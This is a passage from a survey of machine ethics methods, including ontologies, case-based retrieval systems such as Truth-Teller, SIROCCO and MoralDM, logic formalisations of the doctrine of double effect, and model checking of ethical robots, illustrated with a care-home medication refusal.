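Aijaz and colleagues call the result an indication and accept that their rules work best when a case leans clearly one way. The rule for morally grey actions, for instance, requires the good and bad elements to balance exactly and the intention to be neutral. *Bridging Ethics and AI* (Aijaz, 2025), a separate outline of the project, presents the ontology as the first of three phases and leaves moral judgments to a later program that reasons from cases.

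Exceptions are also a problem for standard description logic, because adding a fact never removes a conclusion. Suppose the designer states that the robot must accept every sound refusal, and then learns of a drug that nobody can safely stop taking overnight. If the designer adds that the robot must not accept refusals of this drug, the two statements contradict each other when a resident soundly refuses it. The designer can either rewrite the first statement to exclude the drug, and again for each new exception, or use a defeasible rule language alongside the ontology.

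### A standard vocabulary for robots

IEEE 7007-2021 is an ontology for engineers, lawyers and ethicists to use when discussing the same robot. IEEE (2021), the engineering association that publishes it, suggests using it as a design guideline or reference vocabulary. *Standardizing an Ontology for Ethically Aligned Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, by Houghtaling, Fiorini and colleagues (2023), who worked on the standard, describes a small set of general concepts and four more specialised ontologies. The specialised ontologies cover norms and ethical principles, data privacy, transparency and accountability, and the handling of ethical violations.

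In one of their examples, which is close to Ben's case, a home-care robot accepts an elderly person's refusal to take medicine at the prescribed time, and the recorded rationale is the principle of autonomy. In another, a head nurse asks a delivery robot why a patient's medicine didn't arrive. The standard separates the robot's own records, such as an order that another nurse cancelled, from outside facts, such as an empty stockroom. It also has a place for the source of each piece of information, so the head nurse can check it against the nurses' logs.

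The standard deliberately prescribes no particular norms or ethical theory. To illustrate its use, Houghtaling and colleagues extend it for a robot that advises rescue teams during floods. They add an obligation to send emergency services to high-risk areas and a ban on evacuating people into unsafe ones. A rule disables an evacuation action if the plan leads to an unsafe area. The rescue service has to supply the norms and decide what makes an area unsafe, using the standard's concepts of a norm, a plan and an action.

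Adopting the standard also takes some technical work. Its axioms use a notation for first-order logic, which can express more than OWL, so developers who work in OWL get only an approximate version.

There is more evidence that people have paid attention to the standard than that robots use it. Prestes and Houghtaling (2025) write in *Beyond Industry* that people have promoted and cited it well outside the usual settings for technical standards. A related project is extending it to the risks of AI systems. But the flood robot is an illustration, and no deployed robot is known to run on the standard. Companies could be using it privately as a checklist or glossary, which would leave little public trace. Houghtaling and colleagues expect better validation as people build and deploy applications.

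### An ontology of people's values

By contrast, *Basic Human Values and Moral Foundations Theory in ValueNet Ontology* (De Giorgis, Gangemi and Damiano, 2022) encodes two psychological theories of what people value, partly so that programs can detect those values in text. Shalom Schwartz's theory arranges 19 values in a circle, with conflicting motivations on opposite sides. Moral Foundations Theory pairs each of six values with its violation, such as care with harm and authority with subversion.

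Their worked example concerns two visitors looking at a painting of Pietro Micca, an Italian patriot who died blowing up a tunnel to stop enemy soldiers. One visitor admires his patriotism, while the other thinks he should have put self-preservation first. A reasoner uses the Schwartz module to infer that the first visitor's value has a social focus and the second's a personal one. It doesn't infer which visitor is right, since the theory only describes what people care about. A care robot might use ValueNet to recognise that Ben is appealing to his freedom, but it would need something else to decide whether to accept his refusal.

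Unlike ApplE, ValueNet has been tested on data that its builders didn't write. *Uncovering Values* (Asprino, De Giorgis and colleagues, 2022) used it to label 6,075 tweets that people had already labelled with moral foundations. A program turned each tweet into a graph of concepts and looked up which values those concepts trigger. The overall F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of labelled values that the program finds, was about 45%, level with a language model that had no training on the task. Results varied widely between values. The program found 70% of the tweets labelled as harm but only 11% of those labelled as degradation. Its advantage over the language model was that it could show which words and concepts had triggered each label.

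Lazzari, De Giorgis and colleagues (2024) later tested ValueNet's classes in *Explainable Moral Values*. They had a language model generate sentences from examples of ten values and violations, then used a reasoner to see which of ValueNet's descriptions each sentence fitted. Only 30% of the sentences mainly fitted the intended description. The descriptions share many general roles, such as agent and action, so sentences about quite different values can look alike. Care, for instance, correlated with degradation. Some of the error may come from the sentences, since nobody checked that they expressed the intended values, but Lazzari and colleagues conclude that ValueNet may need finer distinctions. Even so, adding its output to word counts raised the accuracy of most of the classifiers they trained, in the best case from 45% to 62%.

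Members of ValueNet's team took part in both studies. Work on ValueNet began in SPICE, a European project on cultural heritage. *Exploring Values in Museum Artifacts in the SPICE project* (Kadastik, Pedersen and colleagues, 2022) describes a preliminary test of value-based recommendations, run in the same project on a museum collection in Haifa. These are research uses, but neither ApplE nor the IEEE standard has as much documented use.

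Written definitions of values can also help without any formal reasoning. In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) wrote 58 short entries that define and contrast Schwartz's values, and added the two closest entries to each sentence that a model had to label. This improved every type of model they tried. Substituting random entries showed that the large language models had benefited because the entries were relevant, whereas the smaller trained models had benefited mostly from seeing any descriptions of the values.

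### Moral positions in the classes

One objection to all three ontologies is that choosing the classes already takes a moral position. Similar problems arise even in ontologies that aren't about ethics. *Bias in ontologies* (2021) compares widely used general ontologies and points out that one has a class for abstract things while another omits it on philosophical grounds. It also lists political and religious bias, which developers may introduce openly or without noticing.

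ValueNet shows how easily this can happen. It demonstrates value detection with the sentence "We are organizing a protest against dictatorship." The word "protest" triggers subversion, which ValueNet classifies as a violation of authority and describes as a kind of negative value, though many people would call such a protest admirable. The painting example depends on a similar choice. ValueNet places self-preservation under self-direction, which is on the opposite side of the circle from security, where patriotism partly belongs. If ValueNet had treated self-preservation as personal security, which is also one of Schwartz's values, the two visitors would have looked much less opposed.

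In ApplE, every action affects at least one "passive agent". An agent is something that can do and receive actions, such as a person, a company or an animal. A forest is hard to fit into that definition, so harm to the trees is harder to record than harm to a logging company. Yet one of the team's own scenarios concerns deforestation and whether ecosystems have value in themselves.

By design, the axioms of the IEEE standard prevent anyone from ascribing responsibility for a violation to an autonomous system acting alone. If a care robot fails to deliver a medicine, the responsibility may fall on its designers or on the people who configured it, and the robot can share it only as part of a chain that includes humans. Houghtaling and colleagues argue that such systems have no legal personality, can't tell right from wrong, and can't be punished effectively. Someone who thinks that a future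 robot could be a moral agent would reject these axioms.

A defender of ontologies can accept the objection but reply that every system takes positions like these, and that written positions are easier to dispute. A critic can read the argument for the responsibility axiom and propose a different axiom. A model trained on examples may also treat protest as bad, but its critics would have to infer that from its answers, and they could not correct it by moving one class. The 2024 test of ValueNet supports this reply to some extent, because the overlap between descriptions gave its builders specific classes to revise.

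The reply is weaker when few people can read the ontology. IEEE warns that users of its standard need some knowledge of formal logic, which most nurses and residents don't have. It is also harder to notice a missing class than to dispute an existing one. Inviting the people affected to write competency questions would help with both problems. Ben's daughter might ask whether anyone tried to find out why he refused, and the small ontology of his refusals has no way to record that.

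## Encoding past cases and retrieving the relevant ones

A care home that has dealt with refused medicines for a few years has hundreds of decisions on file. The nurses who made them weighed each resident's wishes against the risk without using a formula. When Ben refuses his pill, the robot could find the most similar refusal on file and either show Dana what her colleagues did or follow their decision itself.

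In case-based reasoning, a program matches a new case against a library of past ones, retrieves the closest, reuses or adapts the old solution, and adds the result to the library. *Analogy-Based and Case-Based Reasoning* (2014) notes that the library replaces the usual rules, so builders may only have to work out how to characterise cases. The drawback is that the expert's reasoning stays implicit in the solution. A file may record that a nurse accepted a refusal in March but not why, and the robot needs that reason before it treats Ben's refusal the same way.

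The hard part is finding the closest case. Suppose the file contains a man of Ben's age who refused a vitamin tablet at 8 p.m., and a younger woman who refused a heart drug at breakfast because a neighbour had frightened her about it. The man matches Ben on more of the recorded details. But if Ben has also heard a rumour, a nurse would want to see the woman's case. The program can rank her case first only if the encoding includes the reason for each refusal and weights it more heavily than the hour.

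According to *Case Repositories* (2023), theologians and lawyers between the 14th and 17th centuries called reasoning from cases "casuistry", and some modern scholars rejected it because people could use it to manipulate. Medical ethicists revived it in the 1980s. One of them, Carson Strong, proposed finding, for each option, a clear case in which that option would be justified, and then asking which of these cases the new one most resembles. For Ben, one such case might be a well-informed adult who turns down a minor treatment, and another a confused patient who turns down a vital one.

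### Truth-Teller: comparing two dilemmas

Truth-Teller carries out the comparison at the end of Strong's procedure, but only for dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. McLaren and Ashley (1995) illustrate it with two stories in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*. Victor, a young lawyer, must decide whether to tell his client that he has never handled the type of complex transaction the client needs. Terry, who coaches a children's baseball team, discovers halfway through the season that the star player, Sammie, is three months too old, and must decide whether to ignore it.

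For each story, a human encoder enters who would tell the truth, who would hear it and who else it would affect. The encoder then chooses the relationships between these people, such as attorney and client, from a hierarchy of about 80. The program groups these relationships into broader types, such as high-trust relationships. Finally, the encoder lists the possible actions, the reasons for each and who would benefit.

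| | Victor | Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons to tell | Disclose his inexperience (client); give the client the information a buyer needs (client); avoid unknown future harm (client); earn goodwill (Victor) | Uphold the rules of the game (other teams); set an example of honesty (all the players) |
| Reasons to keep quiet | Make money (Victor); gain professional status (Victor) | Keep a competitive advantage (Terry and his team); spare Sammie distress (Sammie) |

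The reasons form a second hierarchy with four general reasons at the top: fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm. Each entry also includes how critical the consequences are, whether the reason is altruistic and whether an ethical principle supports it.

The program first aligns the two cases. Disclosing inexperience and upholding the rules of a game are different reasons, but both fall under fairness in the hierarchy, so the program pairs them. Setting an example for children has no counterpart in Victor's case, so the program marks it as a difference.

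It then qualifies the reasons, meaning it works out what makes each one stronger or weaker. One reason is stronger than another if its consequences are more critical, or if it rates higher on at least one of trust, duty, altruism and principle and lower on none. Victor's reason from fairness is stronger than Terry's because a lawyer's relationship with a client involves more trust and duty than a coach's relationship with rival players, and the two reasons are equal in every other respect. If one reason involved more trust and the other more altruism, neither would count as stronger, so the program never has to weigh trust against altruism.

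In the last two phases, the program selects the points worth making and turns them into English. The output for Victor and Terry describes what their dilemmas share, then gives arguments for each man having the stronger basis for telling the truth. The argument for Victor is his duty to his client. The arguments for Terry are that he would be setting children an example, that the advantage he would give up is probably small, and that his reasons are all principled and unselfish, whereas Victor may be hoping for goodwill.

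The selection depends on how comparable the cases are. McLaren and Ashley also pair Victor with Josh, who is dealing with a murderer who wants the address of the murderer's only surviving ex-wife. Here the output begins with the threat to her life and describes the dilemmas as difficult to compare. It contains no argument about which man has the better case for honesty.

Five ethicists graded the program's comparisons from 1 to 10, as if grading short answers by undergraduates. Two texts in the first batch were by people, a graduate student in medical ethics and a law professor. The graders knew the batch included texts by both people and the program, but not who or what had written each one.

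| Texts | Reasonableness | Completeness | Sensitivity to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 by Truth-Teller, on random pairs | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 2 by people | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| 5 by Truth-Teller, all involving Victor, graded as a set | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

Two of the program's texts scored higher on every measure than the weaker of the two human texts. That is encouraging for a 1995 program, but two human texts are too few to set a standard, and they covered different pairs of cases from the program's texts. McLaren and Ashley acknowledge both problems. They also think the Victor set scored higher partly because the graders saw more clearly what the program was trying to do. One of the graders was Strong, whose procedure had helped inspire the work.

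The graders' comments are more useful to a designer than their marks. Several complained that the program does not analyze what would follow if the facts were different. Some questioned its more abstract matches. One doubted that gaining professional status and making money belong together under "producing benefit", and McLaren and Ashley wondered whether a narrower class, such as selfish job benefits, would fit better. This is again the problem of choosing classes, and here a poor choice appears directly in the argument the user reads.

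The program's output also depends heavily on how the input is encoded. Victor's story doesn't mention goodwill, money or status. Whoever encoded the case added them, and without those entries the program could not have contrasted Victor's mixed motives with Terry's.

### SIROCCO: finding precedents and principles

Truth-Teller compares two cases that the user provides. SIROCCO, which McLaren built later, searches a library of decided engineering ethics cases for ones that bear on a new case, and also suggests relevant provisions of the professional code. The code and the cases come from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American body whose Board of Ethical Review publishes reasoned opinions.

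An encoder describes each case in a restricted language, using a fixed stock of fact types and recording when each event happened in relation to the others. In simplified form, a case might look like this:

```
1  lawyer hires engineer to inspect building
2  engineer discovers dangerous defects        after 1
3  lawyer tells engineer to keep them secret   after 2
4  engineer informs nobody                     after 3   <- was this ethical?
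```

The order of events can matter. If the lawyer had asked for secrecy before the inspection, the engineer would have agreed to it without knowing what she would find, and deciding later whether to stay silent would mean deciding whether to keep her promise.

A restricted language leaves things out, but it makes two encoders more likely to describe an event the same way. McLaren and Ashley (1999) built a web tool to encourage this consistency. They also tested how sensitive the first phase of retrieval was to small variations in a case's description, which matters when different people write the descriptions.

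Retrieval has two stages, because comparing a new case in detail with every old one would be slow. The program first searches roughly for cases that contain similar types of fact, ignoring how those facts are connected. It then tries to match the most promising cases to the new one fact by fact, checking that the people play corresponding roles and that the events come in a compatible order. A case in which the lawyer discovers the defects and the engineer demands secrecy might match well in the rough search but poorly in the detailed comparison.

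SIROCCO's treatment of principles is its most original feature. The NSPE code requires engineers to hold public safety paramount, but it gives no definition a program could use to decide whether line 4 falls short. McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, argues that it is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to define such principles so that a program can apply them by deduction. But when experts explain their decision in a particular case, they often link a principle to specific facts. McLaren treats these links as an extensional definition, which defines a term by giving instances of it, such as cars, buses and motorcycles for "vehicle".

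Suppose the board has linked public safety to lines 2 and 4, and a new case describes a bridge inspector who finds serious corrosion and mentions it only to her manager. The program can match the discovery and the silence to the earlier facts and suggest the safety principle, although nobody has written a rule about when silence endangers the public. Each new opinion adds instances of the principle, so its meaning can develop without anyone rewriting a definition.

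This is a practical way to handle open texture, and it recovers some of the reasoning that an ordinary case library leaves implicit. But the definition includes only links the board has already made. If the board has never linked privacy to sensors in a building, SIROCCO can't use that link when a case about sensors arrives. The links also don't settle conflicts. They show that public safety and confidentiality both bear on the engineer's silence, but not which should take priority.

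### What the links added

McLaren tested the idea with an ablation experiment, comparing SIROCCO with a version that did not use the experts' links between principles and facts. The complete program was better at predicting which principles and past cases were relevant to new problems. McLaren and Ashley (2000), in *Assessing Relevance with Extensionally Defined Principles and Cases*, had reported a similar advantage over competing approaches that lacked this information.

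SIROCCO also outperformed a program that searched the full text of the cases, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of encoding facts by hand. The text program also lacked the experts' links and case citations, which McLaren partly credits for SIROCCO's advantage. A fairer comparison would use a program that searched the plain text and then used the principles and citations attached to the cases it found. The ablation is better evidence, though it supports the narrower conclusion that recording why experts thought a principle applied helps a program find that principle again.

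The text baseline is also more than two decades old. Full-text search at that time depended heavily on shared words, so an opinion that described an engineer as having "kept silent" could be hard to find with a query about one who "informed nobody". Current language models can easily match the two phrases because they mean much the same. SIROCCO's better result is therefore only weak evidence that hand-encoded facts would still beat text retrieval.

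### A newer comparison on the same kind of cases

ProEthica, a program from Drexel University, also uses the NSPE opinions, but a language model does the encoding that people did for SIROCCO, and people mostly check entries instead of writing them. The model reads an opinion in three passes and extracts nine types of component: roles, states, resources, principles, obligations, constraints, capabilities, actions and events (Rauch and Weber, *ProEthica*, 2026). An ontology defines each type and constrains what the model may produce. From a single case about an engineer's use of AI, the model extracted more than 130 items. A user then reviewed them, changed five definitions, approved three new classes and adjusted one causal chain.

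*Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction* (Rauch and Weber, 2027) tested retrieval on 119 cases, counting a retrieved case as correct if the board had cited it as a precedent. The baseline represented sections of each opinion as embeddings, lists of numbers that a model produces so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. ProEthica instead embeds the extracted components separately. Its structured methods found the cited precedents at three to eight times the rate of random selection and outperformed the baseline. *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation* (Rauch, 2026) reports the same advantage and adds that evaluators with engineering training judged all five of the program's views of a case helpful.

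Structure still seems to help, even against a much stronger text baseline than McLaren's. How much it helps is harder to judge, because a multiple of random selection can describe very different levels of performance. If a program showed a user ten of the 118 other cases, random selection would include about 8% of the cited precedents. Three times that is about 25%, which would leave the user to find most of the precedents, while eight times is about 68%. Citations are also an imperfect standard, since a board may overlook a relevant precedent, and a program that finds it is then scored as wrong.

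Two other features of the test limit what a designer can conclude from it. First, a published opinion contains the board's analysis as well as the facts, whereas an engineer with a new problem has only the facts. If the extracted components draw on the analysis, retrieval will look better on old cases than it will be on new ones. Second, embedded sections are a modest baseline now that a language model can read a long list of case summaries and choose the relevant ones directly. *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis* (Rauch, 2025) reports a preliminary finding that ProEthica's output agreed better with professional standards than that of a language model alone, but gives no figures. The advantage of structure over a current model that simply reads the cases remains unproved.

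Regardless of its accuracy, ProEthica has the benefit of showing which components make two cases similar, whereas embeddings of whole sections yield only a similarity score. A user can see when a precedent involves the same principle but a different role, and can discount it for that reason.

### Advice without a verdict

McLaren's two programs leave the decision to the user. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes both as avoiding moral judgments and giving people information that may help them decide. Wallach (2007) similarly compares the programs to an assistant who does part of a lawyer's research, and adds that they can't easily work together because they represent cases differently.

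McLaren gives his reasons for accepting this limit in *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011). Abstract principles are hard to apply by formal deduction, philosophers don't agree on which ethical theory is best, and turning any of the theories into a program requires simplifying assumptions and subjective interpretation. A program that only presents relevant cases and arguments leaves most of those disputes to its user.

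This would suit Dana, who could read two earlier refusals in a minute, notice that one resident had dementia and ignore that case. It is much less useful to a robot that has to act at 8 p.m. when no nurse is nearby. Even when a person makes the decision, the program influences it through the cases it retrieves. If it retrieves three cases in which nurses accepted a refusal and misses the one that ended in a stroke, Dana may make a worse decision than she would have without help.

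### MoralDM: reaching a decision by rules and analogy

*An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) presents MoralDM, a system that chooses between options and is meant to model how people make moral decisions, including when they reject the option with the best total outcome. In one scenario, a convoy is taking food to a refugee camp during a famine. Redirecting it to a second camp would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Most participants in the original psychological study chose not to redirect it.

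The program starts from the story in simplified English. A language system converts this into logical statements, and a person chooses between possible readings where necessary. The team wanted to avoid writing the statements entirely by hand, both because of the labour and because experimenters might unintentionally encode a story in whatever way produced the right answer. The program's background knowledge consists of 1.2 million facts about everyday objects, people and events from ResearchCyc, a large general knowledge base.

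MoralDM then adds up the consequences. Redirecting the convoy saves 1,000 and costs 100, for a utility of 900, and leaving it alone scores -900. Next, the program checks for sacred values, which a community refuses to trade against anything else. If it finds none, it picks the higher number. Here it finds one, because redirecting the convoy would cause deaths, and this makes it less sensitive to quantities. It treats two utilities A and B as close when

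|A − B| ≤ k × max(|A|, |B|),

where k lies between 0 and 1, and a sacred value raises k. If the utilities are close, a rule selects the option that doesn't violate the sacred value. If they are far apart, the higher number wins even when a sacred value is at stake.

In the convoy example, Dehghani and colleagues raise k from 0 to 1, report that the utilities now count as close, and conclude that the program should leave the convoy alone. The printed formula doesn't give that result, because the difference between 900 and -900 is 1,800, which is greater than 900 even when k is 1. The program may calculate closeness differently, but a reader can't reproduce the decision from the published rule, even though one of the main attractions of an explicit calculation is that it's easy to check.

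Besides applying rules, MoralDM searches for analogies with scenarios it has already solved. It uses the Structure-Mapping Engine, a program that gives more weight to relations between things than to the things themselves. One stored scenario concerns a road safety programme that saves 50 lives a year in one area, when the same money could save 200 in another. The convoy scenario involves trucks and refugees instead of a budget, but in both scenarios an action would save a larger group and cause deaths in a smaller one, so the decision to leave the money where it is carries over to the convoy. MoralDM accepts an analogy only if the match is good enough and the utilities are either close together in both cases or far apart in both. It then follows the choice that the most analogies support. If the rules and the analogies disagree, MoralDM follows the rules.

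A companion paper, *MoralDM* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008), compared the program's choices with those of most participants in two psychological studies. For each scenario, the program's library contained solved versions of the other scenarios from the same study.

| | First study (4 scenarios) | Second study (12 scenarios) | Total (16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Analogy alone | 3 | 11 | 14 |
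| Both together | 4 | 11 | 15 |

The rules failed where nobody had written the necessary knowledge. In a scenario about Israeli settlements, the program had no rule for inferring that the land was a sacred value for Israelis. Analogy supplied an answer because the library held a story with a similar structure, in which saving a nature preserve was a sacred value. Analogy failed on scenarios whose causal structure was unlike anything in the library. Each method filled some of the other's gaps, but together they matched only one more scenario than analogy alone.

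The high scores are less impressive than they look. In another test, MoralDM matched people's choices in all eight scenarios, a result Dehghani and colleagues compare with chance. But they had picked scenarios in which people chose the option with the smaller total utility, so a program that always chose the smaller total would also have scored eight out of eight. A better test would have included scenarios in which people choose the larger total, so that the program had to distinguish the two kinds. The language system also couldn't translate eight of the twelve scenarios from the second study, so the team encoded them by hand, which again raises the risk of tailoring.

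"Correct" here means only that the program agreed with most participants. That is the right standard for a model of human psychology, but someone who thinks that 1,000 lives should outweigh 100 would say the program had accurately reproduced the majority's mistake.

Dehghani and colleagues also tested how the size of the library affects the results. From the eight solved scenarios, they built all 254 possible libraries of one to seven cases and tested the analogical part on the scenarios left out of each. With more cases, it left fewer scenarios unanswered and gave more correct answers. The share of wrong answers rose from 18% to 25%, but this change was not statistically significant. The extra cases mostly led it to answer where it would otherwise have given no answer, and some of those answers were wrong. For a care robot that asks a nurse whenever it finds no match, a larger library could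 therefore reduce interruptions for the nurse without reducing mistakes. All 254 libraries draw on the same eight scenarios, though, so the pattern might not hold for a more varied collection.

A growing library of cases is also a problem for MoralDM, because it compares each new scenario with every stored one. Blass and Forbus (2015), in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, consider this computationally intractable for a library on a human scale. They extended the program with a model of how people retrieve analogies from memory, and examined whether generalisations drawn from several cases work better than individual ones. They chose highly confusable scenarios, which makes their test useful for a care home, where most of the refusals on file will look alike.

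## Writing principles as rules and checking what follows from them

A library of past decisions is little use to a robot facing a problem unlike any in it. The robot then needs a principle it can apply directly, and someone has to write that principle as rules a program can run. Programmers often practise on the doctrine of double effect because it depends on more than outcomes and philosophers have stated it fairly precisely.

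### The doctrine of double effect

The doctrine of double effect covers actions that have both good and bad effects. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2018), in *Cadre déclaratif modulaire d’évaluation d’actions selon différents principes éthiques*, give four conditions for such an action to be permissible. The act itself must be good or neutral, and the agent must not directly intend the bad effect. The good effect must come from the act, not from the bad effect, and must be at least as important as the bad effect.

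A program therefore needs to represent what causes what, which effects are good or bad, how much they matter and what the agent intends. Suppose Ben falls at night and can't get up. The robot can't lift him and its radio link to Dana is down, but it can shout, which will wake Carla in the next room. In one version, Dana is near enough to hear the shout. In the other, she is out of earshot, and help comes only because Carla wakes up and rings her bell.

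```
Both versions
  neutral(shout)
  intends(robot, help_for_ben)
  good(help_for_ben, 10)
  bad(carla_wakes, 1)
  causes(shout, carla_wakes)

Dana nearby
  causes(shout, help_for_ben)

Dana out of earshot
  causes(carla_wakes, help_for_ben)
```

The act, the harm and the benefit are the same in both versions. When Dana is nearby, Carla's lost sleep is a side effect, so the doctrine permits the shout. When Dana is out of earshot, waking Carla is the means of getting help, so the doctrine forbids the shout. If the robot shouts to wake Carla, the designer should also add `intends(robot, carla_wakes)`, and the shout then fails the condition on intention too.

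Most people would want the robot to shout either way. Philosophers usually discuss the doctrine in connection with killing, and a ban on using someone's death as a means is much easier to accept than a ban on using someone's lost sleep. The designer could set a threshold below which a harm may serve as a means, or leave waking someone off the list of bad effects, but the four conditions don't determine which is better.

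### Three programs for one doctrine

A programmer could avoid most of this work by labelling each action with the answer the program would otherwise have to work out. Berreby and colleagues criticise an earlier program by Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya for relying on such labels. The program forbids intentional killing, but the programmer has to state which actions are intentional killings, so every new dilemma needs a new program.

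Their own program works out the answer from a description of events. It uses the event calculus, a logic for describing when events happen and what they change. They wrote it in answer set programming, a form of logic programming that can treat whatever it can't derive as false. The program simulates each option, traces which events caused or prevented others, weighs the good and bad events, and then applies an ethical principle.

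They tested it on a version of the trolley problem. A train is heading for five people. The agent can push one person off a bridge to stop it, or switch it to a track where it will kill two. The program finds that the push causes a collision that prevents the one with the five, so it forbids the push. It permits the switch because the two deaths don't help save the five. The options differ in the number of deaths as well as the causal order, so this comparison is less controlled than the one in Ben's fall.

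In their other example, a doctor must give the same experimental treatment to 100 patients.

| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Double effect | Best total outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | Forbidden | No |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | Permitted | No |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | Forbidden | Yes |

Alpha fails because it kills more people than it cures, and Gamma fails because 30 of its cures come from transplanting the livers of patients it has killed. Beta results in 20 fewer cures than Gamma and only five fewer deaths, so a utilitarian would prefer Gamma.

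The published code also shows how easily a rule can go wrong. The condition that the good must outweigh the bad refers to a principle named `benefitsCosts`, but the code defines that principle as `benC`. As printed, the condition would never apply, and the program would permit Alpha without reporting an error. The published results forbid Alpha, so Berreby and colleagues presumably ran a version with matching names.

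Their program also does not represent intention explicitly, but infers it from the causal order. Someone who pulled the switch because he hated the two people on the side track would therefore get the same verdict as someone who pulled it to save the five. Berreby and colleagues list intention as future work.

*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) presents HERA, a software library for robots. Its causal agency models represent each possible action with the chain of consequences it sets off. The designer also lists what each action is meant to achieve. Each ethical principle is a logical formula, and the program checks whether the formula is true in the model. One model can therefore yield verdicts under double effect, utilitarianism and other principles. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) uses similar formulas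 to explain verdicts. If a plan is impermissible because it involves lying, the program can identify the badness of lying as the reason.

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) uses a richer logic, the deontic cognitive event calculus, which represents events as well as what agents believe, intend and ought to do.

| | What the designer describes | Intention | How the program reaches a verdict |
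|---|---|---|---|
| Berreby and colleagues | Events, with their conditions and effects | Inferred from causal order | Simulates each option and traces causes |
| HERA | Actions and their chains of consequences | Listed for each action | Checks a formula against the model |
| Govindarajulu and Bringsjord | Events and agents' states of mind | Stated in the logic | Looks for a proof |

HERA needs the least representation when the causal story is short, as in Ben's fall. Its models belong to a family that Berreby and colleagues consider weak at representing change over time and at separating actions from omissions. They praise Govindarajulu and Bringsjord for a formalisation that doesn't depend on one situation, but object that its verdicts rest on a notion of provability that the logic can't express. An agent therefore can't use "this action is permissible" as a premise in further reasoning,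 which it might need when judging what another agent did.

A robot's designer can at least read some of its intentions from the goals it is pursuing. Nobody can do that with Ben, so a program that judged his actions would need someone to supply his intentions.

### What a proof adds

All three programs judge situations that someone has described to them. A designer also wants to know what the robot will do in situations nobody has tried.

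Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, imagine a hospital robot with enough power to revive a patient, but not to reach its charger afterwards. If other emergencies are likely later, recharging first may have the higher expected value. They argue that the robot should revive the patient anyway, partly because people wouldn't trust a robot that didn't. They want explicit principles that rule out such choices, with hard guarantees that the robot will comply. Someone who cares only about the number of lives saved might prefer recharging, but would have just as much reason to want the robot's compliance guaranteed.

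A model checker explores every state that a model of a system can reach and looks for any that violates a stated property. In *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis gives the example of a robot that stops if it believes there is an obstacle and follows a path if it believes there is a path. The checker tries all four combinations of having or lacking these beliefs, including the one with both an obstacle and a path, which a tester picking situations by hand might miss. It confirms that the robot always tries to stop when it believes there is an obstacle.

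### Ranking the rules for an unmanned aircraft

In 2016 Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues applied this method to Ethan, a system that chooses between plans for an unmanned aircraft in an emergency. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018), Ethan's designers assumed that earlier testing or verification had already ensured its routine decisions were ethical. In unusual circumstances, a separate planner proposes plans and labels each with the ethical principles it would violate, such as not colliding with people. Ethan then ranks the plans.

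To compare two plans, the method ignores the violations they share and compares the most serious remaining violation in each. The plan with the more serious violation is worse. If these are equally serious, the plan with more violations is worse. Dennis illustrates the ranking with killing, stealing and lying, in that order of seriousness. A plan that involves one theft is therefore worse than one that involves any number of lies.

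In one scenario, the aircraft can turn left and damage itself and airport equipment, turn right and risk hitting people, or continue and risk hitting a manned aircraft. It turns left. The ranking makes this choice easy to explain, but it does not account for probabilities. If the planner labels a plan as risking a collision with people, the plan ranks the same whether the chance of collision is one in a million or one in two. Dennis lists reasoning about risk and uncertainty among the questions still to explore.

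The team ran the model checker in three ways:

- With unnamed plans and every combination of violations, to check that Ethan always chose the least unethical plan.
- With fixed plans, varying which were available, to check that the aircraft landed on a road only if it had no field to land in.
- With fixed plans, varying which succeeded, to check that Ethan still chose the least unethical option.

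The properties held, and this proof is stronger evidence than a few worked scenarios, which were all that many early machine ethics papers offered. But the proof covers only what Ethan does with the labels it receives. If the planner labels a field as empty when children are playing there, Ethan may choose to land in it, and the proof will still be correct.

The team also verified a version of the small robot that keeps a stand-in for a human out of a hole. One result was that the human never falls in if the robot can always find a safe path to a human it believes to be in danger, which depends on its sensors, its speed and the room. The original robot added up weighted scores for danger and progress towards its goal. To verify the program, the team had to replace these with logical comparisons of how bad each outcome was and who would suffer it, so the proof does not automatically apply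 to the original.

### A correct program with the wrong values

A proof also can't show that the designer chose the right values. Dennis describes a smart home that applies a version of double effect. An action must do more good than harm, and the home must not intend any of the harm. The scores are -1 for turning the lights on, -1 for people leaving the house, 10 for people being safe, and either 0 or 2 for being able to see, depending on the context.

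Suppose a fire breaks out at night. If the home turns on the lights and gets everyone out, the total is at least 8, so evacuation passes the first test. But leaving the house has a score of -1, and the home intends people to leave as the means of making them safe, so it does not evacuate them. The designer presumably chose that score because people normally prefer to stay in, which is reasonable when there is no fire.

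A model checker could confirm that this home follows its principle, but it would reveal the mistake only if someone also used it to check that the home evacuates people during a fire. Dennis recommends such sanity checks for overriding safety concerns and legal requirements. They take little effort compared with the rest of the work, but somebody has to think of them. She also suggests that stakeholders could approve the values and rules, though residents who approved a list of scores might not notice that the scores would leave them trapped in a fire. They would be more likely to object if they saw a list of what the home would do.

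### Rules for a dressing robot

Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, involve such people much earlier, when the rules are being written. The paper deals with social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) norms, and its example is a robot that helps a person dress at home.

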